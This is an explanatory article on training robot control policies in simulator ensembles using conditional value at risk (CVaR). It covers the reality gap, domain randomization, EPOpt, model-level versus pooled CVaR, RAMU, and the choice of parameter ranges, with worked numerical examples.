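# Training robot policies on the worst cases of a simulator ensemble: CVaR for sim-to-real transfer

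## Why simulation-trained policies fail on robots, and what an ensemble is for

Sim-to-real transfer means training a robot's controller in a physics simulator and then running it on the physical robot. No simulator matches the robot exactly, and a controller that performs well in simulation often fails on the robot. Some remedies replace the single simulator with an ensemble, a set of simulators that differ in quantities such as mass, friction and delay. Training can then optimize the controller's average performance across the ensemble, or focus on the simulators where it does worst. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a risk measure best known from finance, defines the second objective precisely.

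A legged robot learning to walk across a floor needs a *policy*, a rule that maps what it observes (joint angles, the tilt of its body) to the commands it sends to its motors. In current work the policy is usually a neural network. Each attempt at the walk is an episode. At every time step the robot receives a reward, perhaps its forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, and the total over the episode is the *return*. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network by trial and error to increase the return.

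A simulator of this robot needs numbers as input, called *simulator parameters*, such as the mass of each limb, the damping in each joint, and the delay between a command and the resulting motion. Another parameter is the friction coefficient of the floor, which is the largest sideways force a foot can exert before it slips, divided by the force pressing the foot down. Suppose the engineers have weighed the limbs and timed the motors, but nobody has measured the floor's friction.

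Researchers could avoid this problem by training on a real robot, but a stable gait requires tens of millions of interactions, according to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025). On hardware, that would mean months of continuous operation, with mechanical wear, falls, and a person standing by to reset the machine. In nearly all modern locomotion research, according to the same chapter, policies are therefore trained in simulation first.

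### The reality gap, and how an optimizer exploits it

In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) distinguish the reality gap from the performance gap. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and real environments. The performance gap is the absolute difference between a policy's expected return in simulation and on the robot. Only the performance gap has to be small. They argue that perfectly simulated physics is unattainable but also unnecessary, because a policy can be robust to the differences between the two environments.

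Some of the reality gap comes from wrong numbers, such as a friction coefficient of 1.0 for a floor whose true value is 0.5. The rest comes from wrong or missing equations. Real materials deform under a foot, and friction varies with sliding speed, but most simulators use point contacts and simplified friction laws. A real battery loses voltage under load, which lowers the torque the motors can deliver, but few simulators include a battery. An effect that no parameter setting in the ensemble can reproduce is an *unmodelled effect*. Varying the parameters directly addresses wrong numbers, but it is much less clear how well it handles unmodelled effects, which also matter for transfer. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) attributes failed transfer mainly to actuator dynamics and communication delays, and also to inaccurate models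 of ground contact.

These errors do more harm when they differ between policies, because the optimizer ranks policies by simulated return, which is the real return plus the simulator's error for that policy. A policy can rank highly by walking well or by exploiting a large error in its favour, and its score can be the same in both cases. Suppose the simulated floor has a friction coefficient of 1.0. The fastest gait may push off with nearly all the sideways force that floor can support, since the return doesn't reward keeping a margin. On a real floor with a coefficient of 0.5, the same push makes the foot slide.

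Mordatch, Lowrey and Todorov saw something similar on the Darwin-OP, a small humanoid, in *Ensemble-CIO* (2015). They first planned its motions with a single model, which they had fitted to the robot with some care, assuming a friction coefficient of 0.75. The robot often stayed upright but slipped and slid in place. They concluded that either the assumed friction was wrong or the plan relied too heavily on friction.

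Learned policies are fragile in the same way. In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) trained neural networks to control a simulated one-legged hopper. With a policy trained at one torso mass, the hopper fell over when the mass changed slightly. On hardware, failures can damage equipment. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies*, Xu and Tran (2026) trained a controller to swing a pendulum upright from a moving cart. It succeeded in simulation, but in the laboratory it switched the motor voltage between −10 and +10 volts in under a twentieth of a second, the cart slipped, and a plastic wheel broke about two seconds into the run. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes a policy with which the physical humanoid robot Digit consistently fell over when commanded to walk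 backward.

None of these cases distinguishes exploitation of the simulator from ordinary inaccuracy; Xu and Tran suspect a combination of sensor noise and model mismatch. Better evidence for exploitation comes from simulation-only work. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, a review by Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, cites agents that learned to exploit the physics engine for an unexpected advantage. The simulated return of an optimized policy is thus an optimistic estimate, and the review also covers a measure of that optimism, the simulation optimization bias.

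### Domain randomization

*Domain randomization* takes away the single number that a policy could exploit. At the start of each training episode the software draws a friction coefficient at random, sets the simulator to it, and runs the policy for the whole episode at that value. The distribution it draws from is the *source distribution*. In the usual version, training maximizes the average return over the draws:

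J(θ) = E[ J(θ, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from p

Here θ denotes the policy network's weights, ξ the simulator parameters, p the source distribution, and J(θ, ξ) the expected return in the simulator with parameters ξ. A gait that needs a friction coefficient of 1.0 now falls whenever the sampled floor is slippery, and each fall lowers its score. In the standard form, the policy does not receive the sampled value as an input, so it has to work on different floors without that information.

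Three humanoid projects from 2026 draw friction uniformly from different ranges: *SSR* (2026) from 0.2 to 1.25, *ViLoMan* (2026) from 0.3 to 1.2, and *RPL* (2026) from 0.5 to 1.25. The robots have different tasks, so the ranges need not agree, but a floor with friction 0.3 is within the *SSR* and *ViLoMan* ranges and below the *RPL* range. *SSR* also varies other parameters, including added body mass of up to 12.5 kilograms and action delays of up to two control steps.

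### One true friction

A given pair of feet on a given floor has, to a good approximation, one friction coefficient, but the engineers do not know its value. Their uncertainty is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from not knowing a fixed fact and can be reduced with data. An afternoon of measurements with a force gauge would reduce it considerably. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness that remains even when every parameter is known, such as the noise in a joint sensor. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) illustrates the difference with a biased coin. Repeated flips improve the estimate of how often the coin lands heads but do not make the next flip any less random.

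On this reading, a uniform distribution from 0.3 to 1.2 represents the engineers' uncertainty about the floor. Rajeswaran and colleagues likewise say the source distribution captures a "subjective belief" about the parameters of the target domain, the system on which the policy must ultimately work.

The line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends partly on what the modeller intends to do. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, count an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or better models. If a robot crosses tile, carpet and wet concrete in one day, part of the spread in friction is real variation. *Spectral Signature Mapping from RGB Imagery for Terrain-Aware Navigation* (2025) reports a hardware test in which a four-legged robot walked from rubber onto an oiled whiteboard and back. A controller that assumed constant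 friction failed on the course.

Sensor noise gives the same robot both good and bad episodes, so the average return describes its performance over time. An unknown friction coefficient, however, is the same in every episode on a given floor. If the true value is 0.3, a policy's high returns in simulation at 0.9 don't improve its performance on that floor. A policy with a high average return over the ensemble can therefore fail in every episode on the real robot.

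That is a reason to look at the bad end of the distribution, and *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes a similar case for autonomous driving, where the systems are nearly deterministic and most of the uncertainty comes from lack of information. The reason is not conclusive, because an owner who valued every unit of return equally would still maximize the average over their own beliefs, whatever kind of uncertainty lay behind them. The case for focusing on the tail also requires that a failure does more harm than the return reflects, which is plausible when failures break wheels.

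### The quantile and CVaR

Let R be the return of a fixed policy, which varies because the simulator parameters vary, and let ε be a fraction between 0 and 1, the *tail level*. The ε-quantile q(ε) is the smallest value z for which the probability that R ≤ z is at least ε. It marks the upper edge of the worst ε of cases. CVaR is the average return below that edge:

CVaR(ε) = E[ R | R ≤ q(ε) ]

*Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2015) uses this definition for returns, assuming that R varies continuously. The finance literature defines CVaR for losses instead. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) defines it as the average loss beyond a high threshold, with a probability level β that is commonly 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99. The two definitions are equivalent if a loss is counted as a negative return and ε = 1 − β, so a β of 0.95 corresponds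 to an ε of 0.05.

With a finite sample the calculation needs only sorting. Suppose the engineers test two gaits at ten equally likely friction values and record these (invented) returns, each already averaged over sensor noise:

| Friction | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gait | 10 | 30 | 70 | 90 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 105 | 100 | 100 |
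| Cautious gait | 60 | 70 | 72 | 74 | 76 | 76 | 76 | 76 | 76 | 64 |

At ε = 0.2, the tail holds 0.2 × 10 = 2 returns. For the fast gait, the two lowest returns are 10 and 30. The quantile is the larger of the two, 30, and CVaR is their average, 20. The worst case is 10 and the mean of all ten returns is 80. For the cautious gait, the two lowest returns are 60 and 64, so CVaR is 62, the worst case is 60 and the mean is 72. These two returns come from opposite ends of the friction range. The tail can include both because it consists of the lowest returns, wherever in the parameter range they occur.

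CVaR is never lower than the worst case or higher than the mean. It averages the lowest returns, so it cannot be below the lowest one, and including the remaining, higher returns can only raise it. For the fast gait, CVaR rises from 10 at ε = 0.1, where it includes only the worst return, to 20 at ε = 0.2, 59 at ε = 0.5 and 80 at ε = 1, where it equals the mean.

Maximizing the mean selects the fast gait, 80 against 72, while maximizing CVaR at ε = 0.2 selects the cautious one, 62 against 20. Caution need not lower a real policy's average performance this much. Rajeswaran and colleagues saw almost no loss on their simulated hopper, although Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, describe reduced performance as a drawback of randomized training even in its ordinary form, which maximizes the mean.

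### Where the method came from

Robust control, a branch of control theory, had long handled uncertain systems by max-min design, which picks the controller whose worst outcome across a set of possible systems is best. It typically assigns no probabilities to those systems, so a single system with an implausible floor can determine a walking robot's whole gait. Rajeswaran and colleagues note that most results in robust control concern linear systems or problems with finitely many states.

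In 1995, Jakobi and others added noise to the simulated sensors and actuators during learning, in what Muratore and colleagues describe as arguably the first sim-to-real transfer. Twenty years later, after their single-model plans had failed on the Darwin-OP robot, Mordatch and colleagues planned each motion over ten perturbed models and reported success rates of 90 per cent for forward walking, 95 per cent for sideways walking and 80 per cent for turning. They minimized the average cost over the ten models rather than the worst-case cost. They varied limb masses, centres of mass and the positions of the contact points, but left friction fixed.

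Also in 2015, Tamar and colleagues showed how to improve CVaR by sampling when the policy itself affects the distribution of outcomes, and tried the method on Tetris. EPOpt (Ensemble Policy Optimization) combined these approaches in 2016, using a continuous distribution over simulator parameters, a neural network policy, and updates computed only from the worst fraction of simulated episodes. Rajeswaran and colleagues presented the objective as a softened form of max-min and tested it only in simulation.

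Domain randomization spread from 2017, when Sadeghi and Levine used it for indoor drone flight. It was used for walking quadrupeds in 2018 and for a robot hand that manipulates objects by 2020. Muratore and colleagues define the technique by the average return, with no extra weight on the tail. Aljalbout and colleagues now count it among the most widely used ways of overcoming the reality gap, and say it helped drones race at the level of human champions.

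## Stating the objective: what the worst cases are taken over

Each floor in the friction table had a single return, averaged over sensor noise. A simulator instead produces *rollouts*, single simulated episodes, and a rollout can go badly because the floor is slippery or because of bad luck on a good floor. Training on the worst cases therefore requires deciding whether a case is a floor or a rollout. EPOpt's written objective ranks floors, but its algorithm ranks rollouts.

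### EPOpt's formula and EPOpt's algorithm

A simulator with one fixed setting of its parameters is a *model*. Rajeswaran and colleagues average J(θ, ξ), the policy's expected return in one model, over the fraction ε of models in which it is lowest:

maximize E[ J(θ, ξ) | J(θ, ξ) ≤ q(ε) ], with ξ drawn from p

Here q(ε) is the ε-quantile of J(θ, ξ) over the source distribution p. This objective is the *model-level* CVaR. Which models fall in the tail depends on the policy. For example, if a policy improves on slippery floors, its worst cases may become high-friction floors.

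In each iteration, the algorithm draws 240 parameter settings, runs one rollout of up to 1,000 time steps in each, sorts the 240 returns and updates the policy on the lowest fraction ε, about 24 rollouts at ε = 0.1. Each return is the expected return for its parameter setting plus random variation from that rollout. Sorting by return therefore selects the tail of the *pooled* CVaR, the CVaR of the return when both the parameters and the randomness within rollouts vary.

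Luck in these experiments comes from the starting position, which varies between rollouts, and from the normally distributed noise that the policy adds to its motor commands. The noise helps the policy explore during training, but engineers can switch it off on the robot, so the pooled CVaR penalizes some randomness that the deployed policy need not have.

### Ten models, two answers

Suppose there are ten equally likely models. In one of them the policy always returns 40. In each of the other nine it returns 100 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2.

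The expected return is 40 in the bad model and 0.8 × 100 = 80 in each of the others. At ε = 0.1, the worst tenth of the models contains only the bad one, so the model-level CVaR is 40.

The pooled CVaR is computed over individual rollouts. A fraction 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 of them return 0, 0.10 return 40, and the remaining 0.72 return 100. The zeros more than fill the worst tenth, so the pooled CVaR is 0 and the tail contains no rollout from the bad model. A batch of 240 would contain about 43 zeros, all from models in which the policy does well on average. It would also contain about 24 rollouts from the bad model, but normally none of these would reach the update.

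| ε | Model-level CVaR | Pooled CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 72 | 52 |
| 1 | 76 | 76 |

At ε = 1, the model-level and pooled CVaR are equal, because averaging within each model and then across models gives the same number as averaging all rollouts at once. At smaller values of ε, different improvements raise them. For example, at ε = 0.1, increasing the return in the bad model from 40 to 60 raises the model-level CVaR from 40 to 60 but leaves the pooled CVaR at 0. If training instead halves the failure probability in the other nine models, the pooled CVaR rises from 0 to 4 and the model-level CVaR stays at 40.

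Either preference can be reasonable. If a robot will work on one unknown floor for years and that floor is the bad one, its average return will be 40. Model-level CVaR addresses that risk. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* defines the same quantity under the name Bayesian epistemic CVaR, but in its option-pricing test, the policy trained on this objective was overly cautious.

If a single fall would end the deployment, the 18 per cent of rollouts that return 0 are the greater worry, whatever causes them. In *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) deliberately combine the risk from uncertainty about the environment with the risk from chance events within it, because the outcome matters however much each contributes. Their example is a taxi service whose worst journeys have both unexpectedly heavy traffic that day and a chance run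 of red lights.

### When the difference matters, and what it costs to remove

The choice between pooled and model-level CVaR hardly matters in a nearly deterministic simulator. If every rollout's return lies within some distance d of its model's expected return, the pooled CVaR is at most d below the model-level CVaR. Rajeswaran and colleagues tested their hopper policy, trained at ε = 0.1, on many combinations of torso mass and friction. The 10th percentile of its returns in each model nearly coincided with the expected return, which is some evidence that the gap between formula and algorithm was probably small for the finished policy. The gap may have been larger early in training, when a half-trained hopper falls in some rollouts and not in others.

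Separating the two kinds of uncertainty takes several rollouts per model. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) does this for meta-reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns to adapt to each new task from its recent experience. The procedure runs M rollouts in each sampled task, averages their returns, ranks the tasks by that average, and trains on every rollout from the lowest-ranked tasks, including rollouts that went well, which EPOpt's rule would discard. The method improved the tail returns in a navigation problem but failed to learn at all in several continuous-control environments. A variant that samples hard tasks more often instead of discarding easy ones did learn there. EPOpt discards the same fraction of its data, so the failure is not evidence against ranking by task in particular.

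Running M rollouts on each of N models takes N × M rollouts in total. This scheme is called nested simulation, and *Efficient Nested Simulation Experiment Design via the Likelihood Ratio Method* (2020) describes the number of runs it needs as a challenge. The paper also notes that the standard versions use the runs at one parameter setting to learn only about that setting. With ten rollouts per model, EPOpt would need 2,400 rollouts per iteration instead of 240. If the total stayed at 240, there would be only 24 models, and the worst tenth would consist of two or three.

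Zhu, Liu and Zhou (2015), in *Risk Quantification in Stochastic Simulation under Input Uncertainty*, worked out how to split a fixed budget of simulation runs between the number of models, N, and the number of runs per model, M. Using too few models makes the estimate noisy, with an error that shrinks as 1/√N. Using too few runs per model biases the estimate, because some models look worst only through unlucky runs, and this bias shrinks as 1/M. The two errors balance when N grows in proportion to M². In their test case for the worst 5 per cent, the best split of about 10,000 runs was 824 models with 13 runs each, and the best split of a million runs was 17,758 models with 57 runs each.

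That test case also shows the size of the bias. The models' means and the noise within each model both follow a standard normal distribution, so the exact model-level CVaR is easy to calculate. At ε = 0.05 it is −2.06, counted as a return. One run per model, as in EPOpt, gives −2.92 however many models the software samples. Thirteen runs per model give −2.14. These figures are for measuring one fixed policy, and training would have to repeat the measurement after every update.

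### CVaR as a bounded change of beliefs

CVaR has a second definition, its *dual form*, which makes no mention of a tail. For the model-level version it reads:

CVaR(ε) = minimum over w of E[ w(ξ) J(θ, ξ) ], subject to 0 ≤ w(ξ) ≤ 1/ε and E[ w(ξ) ] = 1

The function w multiplies the probability density of each parameter value. The condition E[ w(ξ) ] = 1 keeps the total probability at 1, and the upper limit prevents any density from rising by more than a factor of 1/ε. CVaR is the lowest mean return that an adversary can produce by reweighting the source distribution within these limits. It does this by giving the largest permitted weight, 1/ε, to the worst fraction ε of models, which uses all the available probability because ε × 1/ε = 1. Every other model gets zero weight, so the mean return is the tail average.

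In the ten-model example at ε = 0.1, the adversary can multiply a model's probability by up to 10. It raises the bad model's probability from 0.1 to 1, so the expected return is 40. At ε = 0.2 the limit is 5, so the bad model's probability can rise only to 0.5. The other half of the probability goes to models that return 80 on average, so the expected return is 60.

For the pooled CVaR, the adversary may reweight the random transitions as well as the models. Rigter and colleagues prove that, along any path through an episode, the factor applied to the model times the factors applied to the transitions may not exceed 1/ε. In the example, the adversary drops the bad model, which raises the combined probability of the other nine from 0.9 to 1, a factor of 1.11. It then raises their failure probability from 0.2 to 1, a factor of 5. The product is 5.6, under the limit of 10, and the mean return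 is 0. An adversary that can reweight both can lower the mean return at least as much as one that can reweight only the models, so the pooled CVaR never exceeds the model-level CVaR.

The dual form shows what CVaR guarantees when the source distribution is wrong. Suppose engineers gave slippery floors a probability of 2 per cent when 20 per cent would have been right, and their beliefs about floors were otherwise sound. At ε = 0.1 the dual form allows probabilities to increase by up to a factor of 10, so the policy's mean return under the corrected distribution is still at least its model-level CVaR. This guarantee applies to the average over a distribution of floors, and the return on a particular floor can be lower. For example, if the source distribution of friction is uniform from 0.3 to 1.2, the adversary at ε = 0.1 has to spread its weight over friction values with a total width of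 at least 0.09, and the return at the worst value may be below the average over those values.

Reweighting also cannot add probability where there was none, because if p(ξ) = 0, then w(ξ) × p(ξ) = 0 for every permitted w. *RPL* draws friction from 0.5 upwards, so no choice of ε would give any weight to a floor with friction 0.3. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about classifiers, that the worst case within the set of permitted reweightings offers no protection if the true distribution lies outside that set. A robot has the same problem in practice whenever its real environment lies outside the ensemble.

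### Other places to apply the risk measure

EPOpt draws the simulator parameters once per episode and uses the return of the whole episode. RAMU, the method in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023), instead applies a risk measure at every transition. *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* (Shi, Bai and colleagues, 2023) applies CVaR to a distribution of returns that a neural network learns inside a randomized simulator.

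| Method | What the risk measure ranks | Uncertainty it penalizes |
|---|---|---|
| EPOpt's formula | The expected return of each model | Epistemic |
| EPOpt's algorithm | The return of each rollout | Epistemic and aleatoric, pooled |
| RAMU | At each step, the expected future return under each transition model | Epistemic, as if the robot could change at every step |
| Shi and colleagues | The return still to come, given the current observation | Aleatoric, plus whatever the observation leaves unknown about the parameters |

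**RAMU.** A transition model gives the probabilities of the next state when the robot takes a certain action in a certain state. Queeney and Benosman place a distribution over such models at every state and action, and define the value Q of taking action a in state s by a recursion:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ ρ( E[ Q(s′, a′) ] )

Here r is the immediate reward, γ is a discount factor below 1, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The expectation E averages over the noise within one transition model, and the risk measure ρ then acts across the transition models. CVaR and the mean are both permitted choices of ρ. The experiments use the Wang transform, which gives some weight to every outcome but more to the bad ones. The method also limits a safety cost, applying the risk measure to it in the same way.

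The recursion treats the transition models at different states and actions as independent, an assumption called rectangularity. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, study a similar recursion with CVaR. Written out in full, it contains an independent draw of the unknown parameters at every step, whereas a real robot's parameters mostly stay fixed. Suppose a robot carries a load that sits too far to the left or too far to the right, with equal probability, and its route has one left turn and one right turn. The robot loses 10 on the left turn if the load is on the left, and 10 on the right turn if the load is on the right. Its total is −10 either way, so the model-level CVaR is −10 at every ε. If CVaR at ε = 0.5 is instead applied at each turn, the worst half is the left-hand load on the left turn and the right-hand load on the right turn, which gives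 a total of −20 that no fixed load can produce.

In dual terms, CVaR at each transition gives the adversary a new budget at every step. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts this with CVaR of the whole return, where a single budget covers the trajectory. At ε = 0.1, CVaR of the whole return lets the adversary make an episode at most 10 times as likely, while CVaR at each transition allows a factor of up to 10 per step, or up to 1,000 after three steps.

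Redrawing the parameters without any risk measure errs in the opposite direction, by understating the risk. Rigter and colleagues tested a six-round betting game with an unknown but fixed chance of winning, which averaged about 91 per cent under the prior. If each round were an independent draw at that average, the probability of six straight losses would be less than one in a million. Under the prior it is almost 2 per cent, because a player who draws a bad game has the same low chance of winning in every round. A planner that used the average chance of winning had a CVaR of 0 at ε = 0.03, while their method kept almost all of the starting stake of 10. EPOpt draws the parameters once per episode, so a bad draw lasts for the whole episode, as it does in this game.

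RAMU's assumption makes it convenient to use, because the recursion fits standard learning algorithms and needs data from only one training environment. For each observed transition, the software makes five altered copies by stretching or shrinking the change of state by 10 per cent on average, and applies the risk measure to them. In simulated control tasks, 80 per cent of the trained policies met the safety limit across altered test environments, compared with 51 per cent for ordinary safe reinforcement learning. Replacing the Wang transform with the plain mean gave 74 per cent, so most of the improvement came from the altered copies and a smaller part from risk aversion.

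Queeney and Benosman call the uncertainty that RAMU penalizes "model uncertainty" and describe it as irreducible, reserving "epistemic" for estimation error that data can reduce during training. By Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's criterion, however, uncertainty about a friction coefficient that engineers could measure is epistemic. The distinction matters in practice because aversion to epistemic uncertainty can fade with more data, while aversion to sensor noise would not. For problems with finitely many states, Wang and Zhou update the distribution over models as data arrive, and the pessimism of their value estimates shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations.

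**A learned return distribution.** Shi and colleagues train a four-legged robot with a *distributional critic*, a network that estimates the whole distribution of future return instead of only its mean. The policy maximizes the average of the lower half of that distribution, which is CVaR at ε = 0.5. The critic makes a new estimate in every state, so the lower half always covers returns from that state to the end of the episode.

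They describe the spread that the critic learns as aleatoric uncertainty, and much of it is. The simulator pushes the robot at random every five seconds. It also imposes large penalties, with a probability of one in ten thousand, when the body tilts too far or a joint exceeds a limit on speed, acceleration or torque. These penalties barely change the mean return but lengthen the lower tail. However, the simulator also varies friction from 0.5 to 1.5 and the mass of the body by up to a kilogram, and the critic does not receive these values. If two floors with different friction produce the same observations, the critic learns a mixture of their returns, and the policy's risk aversion then applies to the unknown friction as well as to the random pushes. That part of the spread narrows to the extent that the robot's motion reveals the friction.

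*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) has the same mixture and uses CVaR of the return at ε = 0.25. It randomizes joint gain and joint damping, which are nearly fixed for a given robot, and adds noise to four kinds of sensor reading. Published tail levels are therefore hard to compare across methods, and a smaller one does not necessarily mean a more cautious robot. EPOpt's 0.1 refers to rollouts across a range of masses, frictions and joint properties, while the 0.5 of Shi and colleagues refers to the remaining return in a simulator with deliberately added rare penalties.

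## Choosing which parameters vary and how widely

A tail level is a fraction of the source distribution, so ε = 0.1 has no physical meaning until engineers have chosen that distribution. They must decide which parameters to vary, the shape and width of each range, whether parameters should vary together, and whether to fit the ranges to data from the robot. Ordinary domain randomization requires the same decisions, but a tail objective is much more sensitive to what happens at the edges of the ranges.

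### How the edge of a range decides the policy

Suppose a fast policy returns 100 on any floor with a friction coefficient of at least 0.4, but falls immediately on anything more slippery and returns 0. A cautious policy returns 70 on every floor. If friction in training is uniform from 0.4 to 1.0, the fast policy never falls, and its CVaR is 100 at every tail level ε, compared with 70 for the cautious policy.

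If we lower the bottom of the range to 0.36, the range is 0.64 wide, and 0.04 / 0.64 = 6.25 per cent of the floors are too slippery for the fast policy. Its mean return is then 93.75. At ε = 0.1, CVaR is the average return on the worst 10 per cent of floors. For the fast policy, these are the 6.25 per cent with a return of 0 and another 3.75 per cent with a return of 100, so its CVaR is 0.0375 × 100 / 0.1 = 37.5. Maximizing the mean still selects the fast policy, while maximizing CVaR selects the cautious one.

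If the probability p of a slippery floor is no larger than ε, the fast policy's CVaR is 100 × (1 − p/ε), which exceeds 70 only when p is below 0.3ε. At ε = 0.1 this limit is 3 per cent, and p reaches it when the lower end of the range falls to about 0.38. For the mean (ε = 1) the limit is 30 per cent, and the lower end would have to fall to about 0.14. The result of training on the tail at ε = 0.1 therefore depends on whether a slippery floor has a probability of 2 or 4 per cent, and engineers seldom have good evidence about that.

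The harmless end of the range matters as well:

| Friction range | Slippery floors | Fast policy, mean | Fast policy, CVaR at ε = 0.1 | Cautious policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to 1.0 | 0% | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| 0.36 to 1.0 | 6.25% | 93.75 | 37.5 | 70 |
| 0.36 to 1.7 | 2.99% | 97.0 | 70.1 | 70 |

The last row has the same slippery floors as before, but the extra high-friction floors make them a smaller share of the ensemble, so the fast policy again scores best. Widening a range as a precaution can therefore make the trained policy less cautious if the new cases are easy.

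### EPOpt's hopper distribution

For the one-legged hopper, Rajeswaran and colleagues varied four parameters, each with a normal distribution cut off at fixed limits:

| Parameter | Limits | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torso mass | 3 to 9 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Ground friction | 1.5 to 2.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Joint damping | 1 to 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Armature (joint inertia) | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

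Torso mass and friction had the largest effect on performance. The distribution specifies no correlations between the parameters. Its friction range of 1.5 to 2.5 is well above the humanoid ranges, which stop at 1.25, so it describes a benchmark more than a real floor.

The shape of the distribution affects the tail as much as its limits do. Under the normal distribution, the lightest tenth of the torsos have masses from 3 to about 4.2. Under a uniform distribution with the same limits, they would have masses from 3 to 3.6. If light torsos are the hard ones, training at ε = 0.1 therefore concentrates on more extreme robots with the uniform distribution than with the normal one.

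Rajeswaran and colleagues made the distribution broad enough that their test robots lay close to its high-density region. They could do this because the test robots were simulated. With a real robot, someone has to choose the ranges without knowing the robot's true parameters, and often does so informally. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on robot arms, says its ranges broadly cover plausible variations and were not extensively tuned.

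### Which parameters to vary

To a first approximation, the spread in return due to one parameter is the return's sensitivity to that parameter multiplied by the engineers' uncertainty about it. Engineers may therefore need to randomize an unmeasured delay whose effect per millisecond is modest, but not a limb mass that strongly affects the motion, if somebody has weighed the limb.

After their pendulum controller broke a wheel, Xu and Tran used a sensitivity analysis to choose which parameters to vary. They simulated the cart and pendulum without a controller and calculated how strongly each physical parameter changed the motion. They then picked three motor parameters with low to moderate influence (the rotor's inertia, the torque constant and the back-EMF constant, which relates motor speed to voltage) and varied each by up to 5 per cent. They avoided the most influential parameters because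 they trusted their model and an earlier balancing controller had transferred without any randomization. Of the swing-up controllers they tried in the laboratory, only the one trained with these three parameters varying worked. The failures included controllers trained with no variation and controllers trained with either four or all of the physical parameters varying by up to 10 per cent. The number of parameters and the width of the ranges changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, and Xu and Tran call it a limited campaign.

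Some hardware results suggest that randomizing the dynamics may be unnecessary. Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, trained a four-legged Laikago robot to walk, trot and pace in a single simulator with fixed parameters. The policies worked on the real robot without further training, although an earlier project with the same robot model had failed at direct transfer. On hardware, the trotting policy carried an extra 10 kilograms and the pacing policy 8, and both tolerated 16 milliseconds of added delay. For comparison, the robot's own delay is under 4 milliseconds, and the manufacturer's figure for body mass is typically within 5 per cent of the true value.

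Xie and colleagues traced the difference from the earlier project to two design choices. Their policy received an estimate of the body's velocity, and their joint controllers were soft, with a gain of 40 compared with 220 in the earlier project. When they removed the velocity estimate or raised the gain to 160, the policies failed on the robot, even with mass, inertia, gain and delay randomized. In simulation, the pacing policy without velocity feedback tolerated a delay of 38 milliseconds with randomization, up from 12, but the extra mass it could carry fell from 18 to 9 kilograms, even though mass was one of the randomized parameters.

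Randomization also slowed the robot when it wasn't needed. With the good design, the trotting robot's top speed was 1.1 metres per second without randomization and 0.9 with it, both in simulation and on hardware. Varying only the delay, by up to 20 milliseconds, raised the tolerated delay from 17 to 32 milliseconds in simulation and on the robot. Xie and colleagues conclude that engineers should randomize only parameters with a demonstrated problem. They tested one policy per gait on hardware, and they expect faster motions such as jumping to have a larger reality gap. They also trained on the average return. A tail objective gives more weight to the extremes of each range, so training with an unnecessary 20-millisecond delay would probably reduce the robot's speed more.

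Evidence from other robots is mixed. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports success with fewer parameters and wider ranges than a comparable project used, and says this made tuning quicker. It found no clear benefit from randomizing actuator gains. In *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023) found it essential to vary more than the one parameter they cared about, the unknown centre of mass of a box pushed by a robot arm. The arm moved smoothly on hardware only when training also varied the box's mass, the surface friction, and the damping and friction of the arm's joints, 17 parameters in all.

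Adding parameters also changes the worst cases. If four parameters vary independently, about 19 per cent of the sampled models have at least one of them in its worst twentieth. With 17 parameters the figure is 58 per cent. One bad value is then common, so the worst tenth will mostly contain models in which several parameters are bad at once, and a policy trained on that tail learns to handle these chance combinations. *HORIZON* (2026), which trains policies for extreme physical conditions, sorts the parameters into seven groups and widens the ranges in one group at a time, so that a new failure can be traced to the group that changed.

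### Too narrow and too wide

Ranges can be too narrow or too wide. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* compares three sets of ranges by how closely a humanoid follows a commanded forward speed. The error was 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.27 with wide ones and 0.20 with an intermediate set. The errors in sideways speed and turning hardly changed, so the best width depends partly on which behaviour the engineers measure.

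*Physical AI* (2026) points out that a range containing the true value helps little if the distribution puts almost no probability near that value. This happens easily when many parameters vary. If the middle half of each range is close enough to the real robot, a uniform distribution over four parameters puts one draw in 16 in that region, and one over 17 parameters puts fewer than one in 100,000 there.

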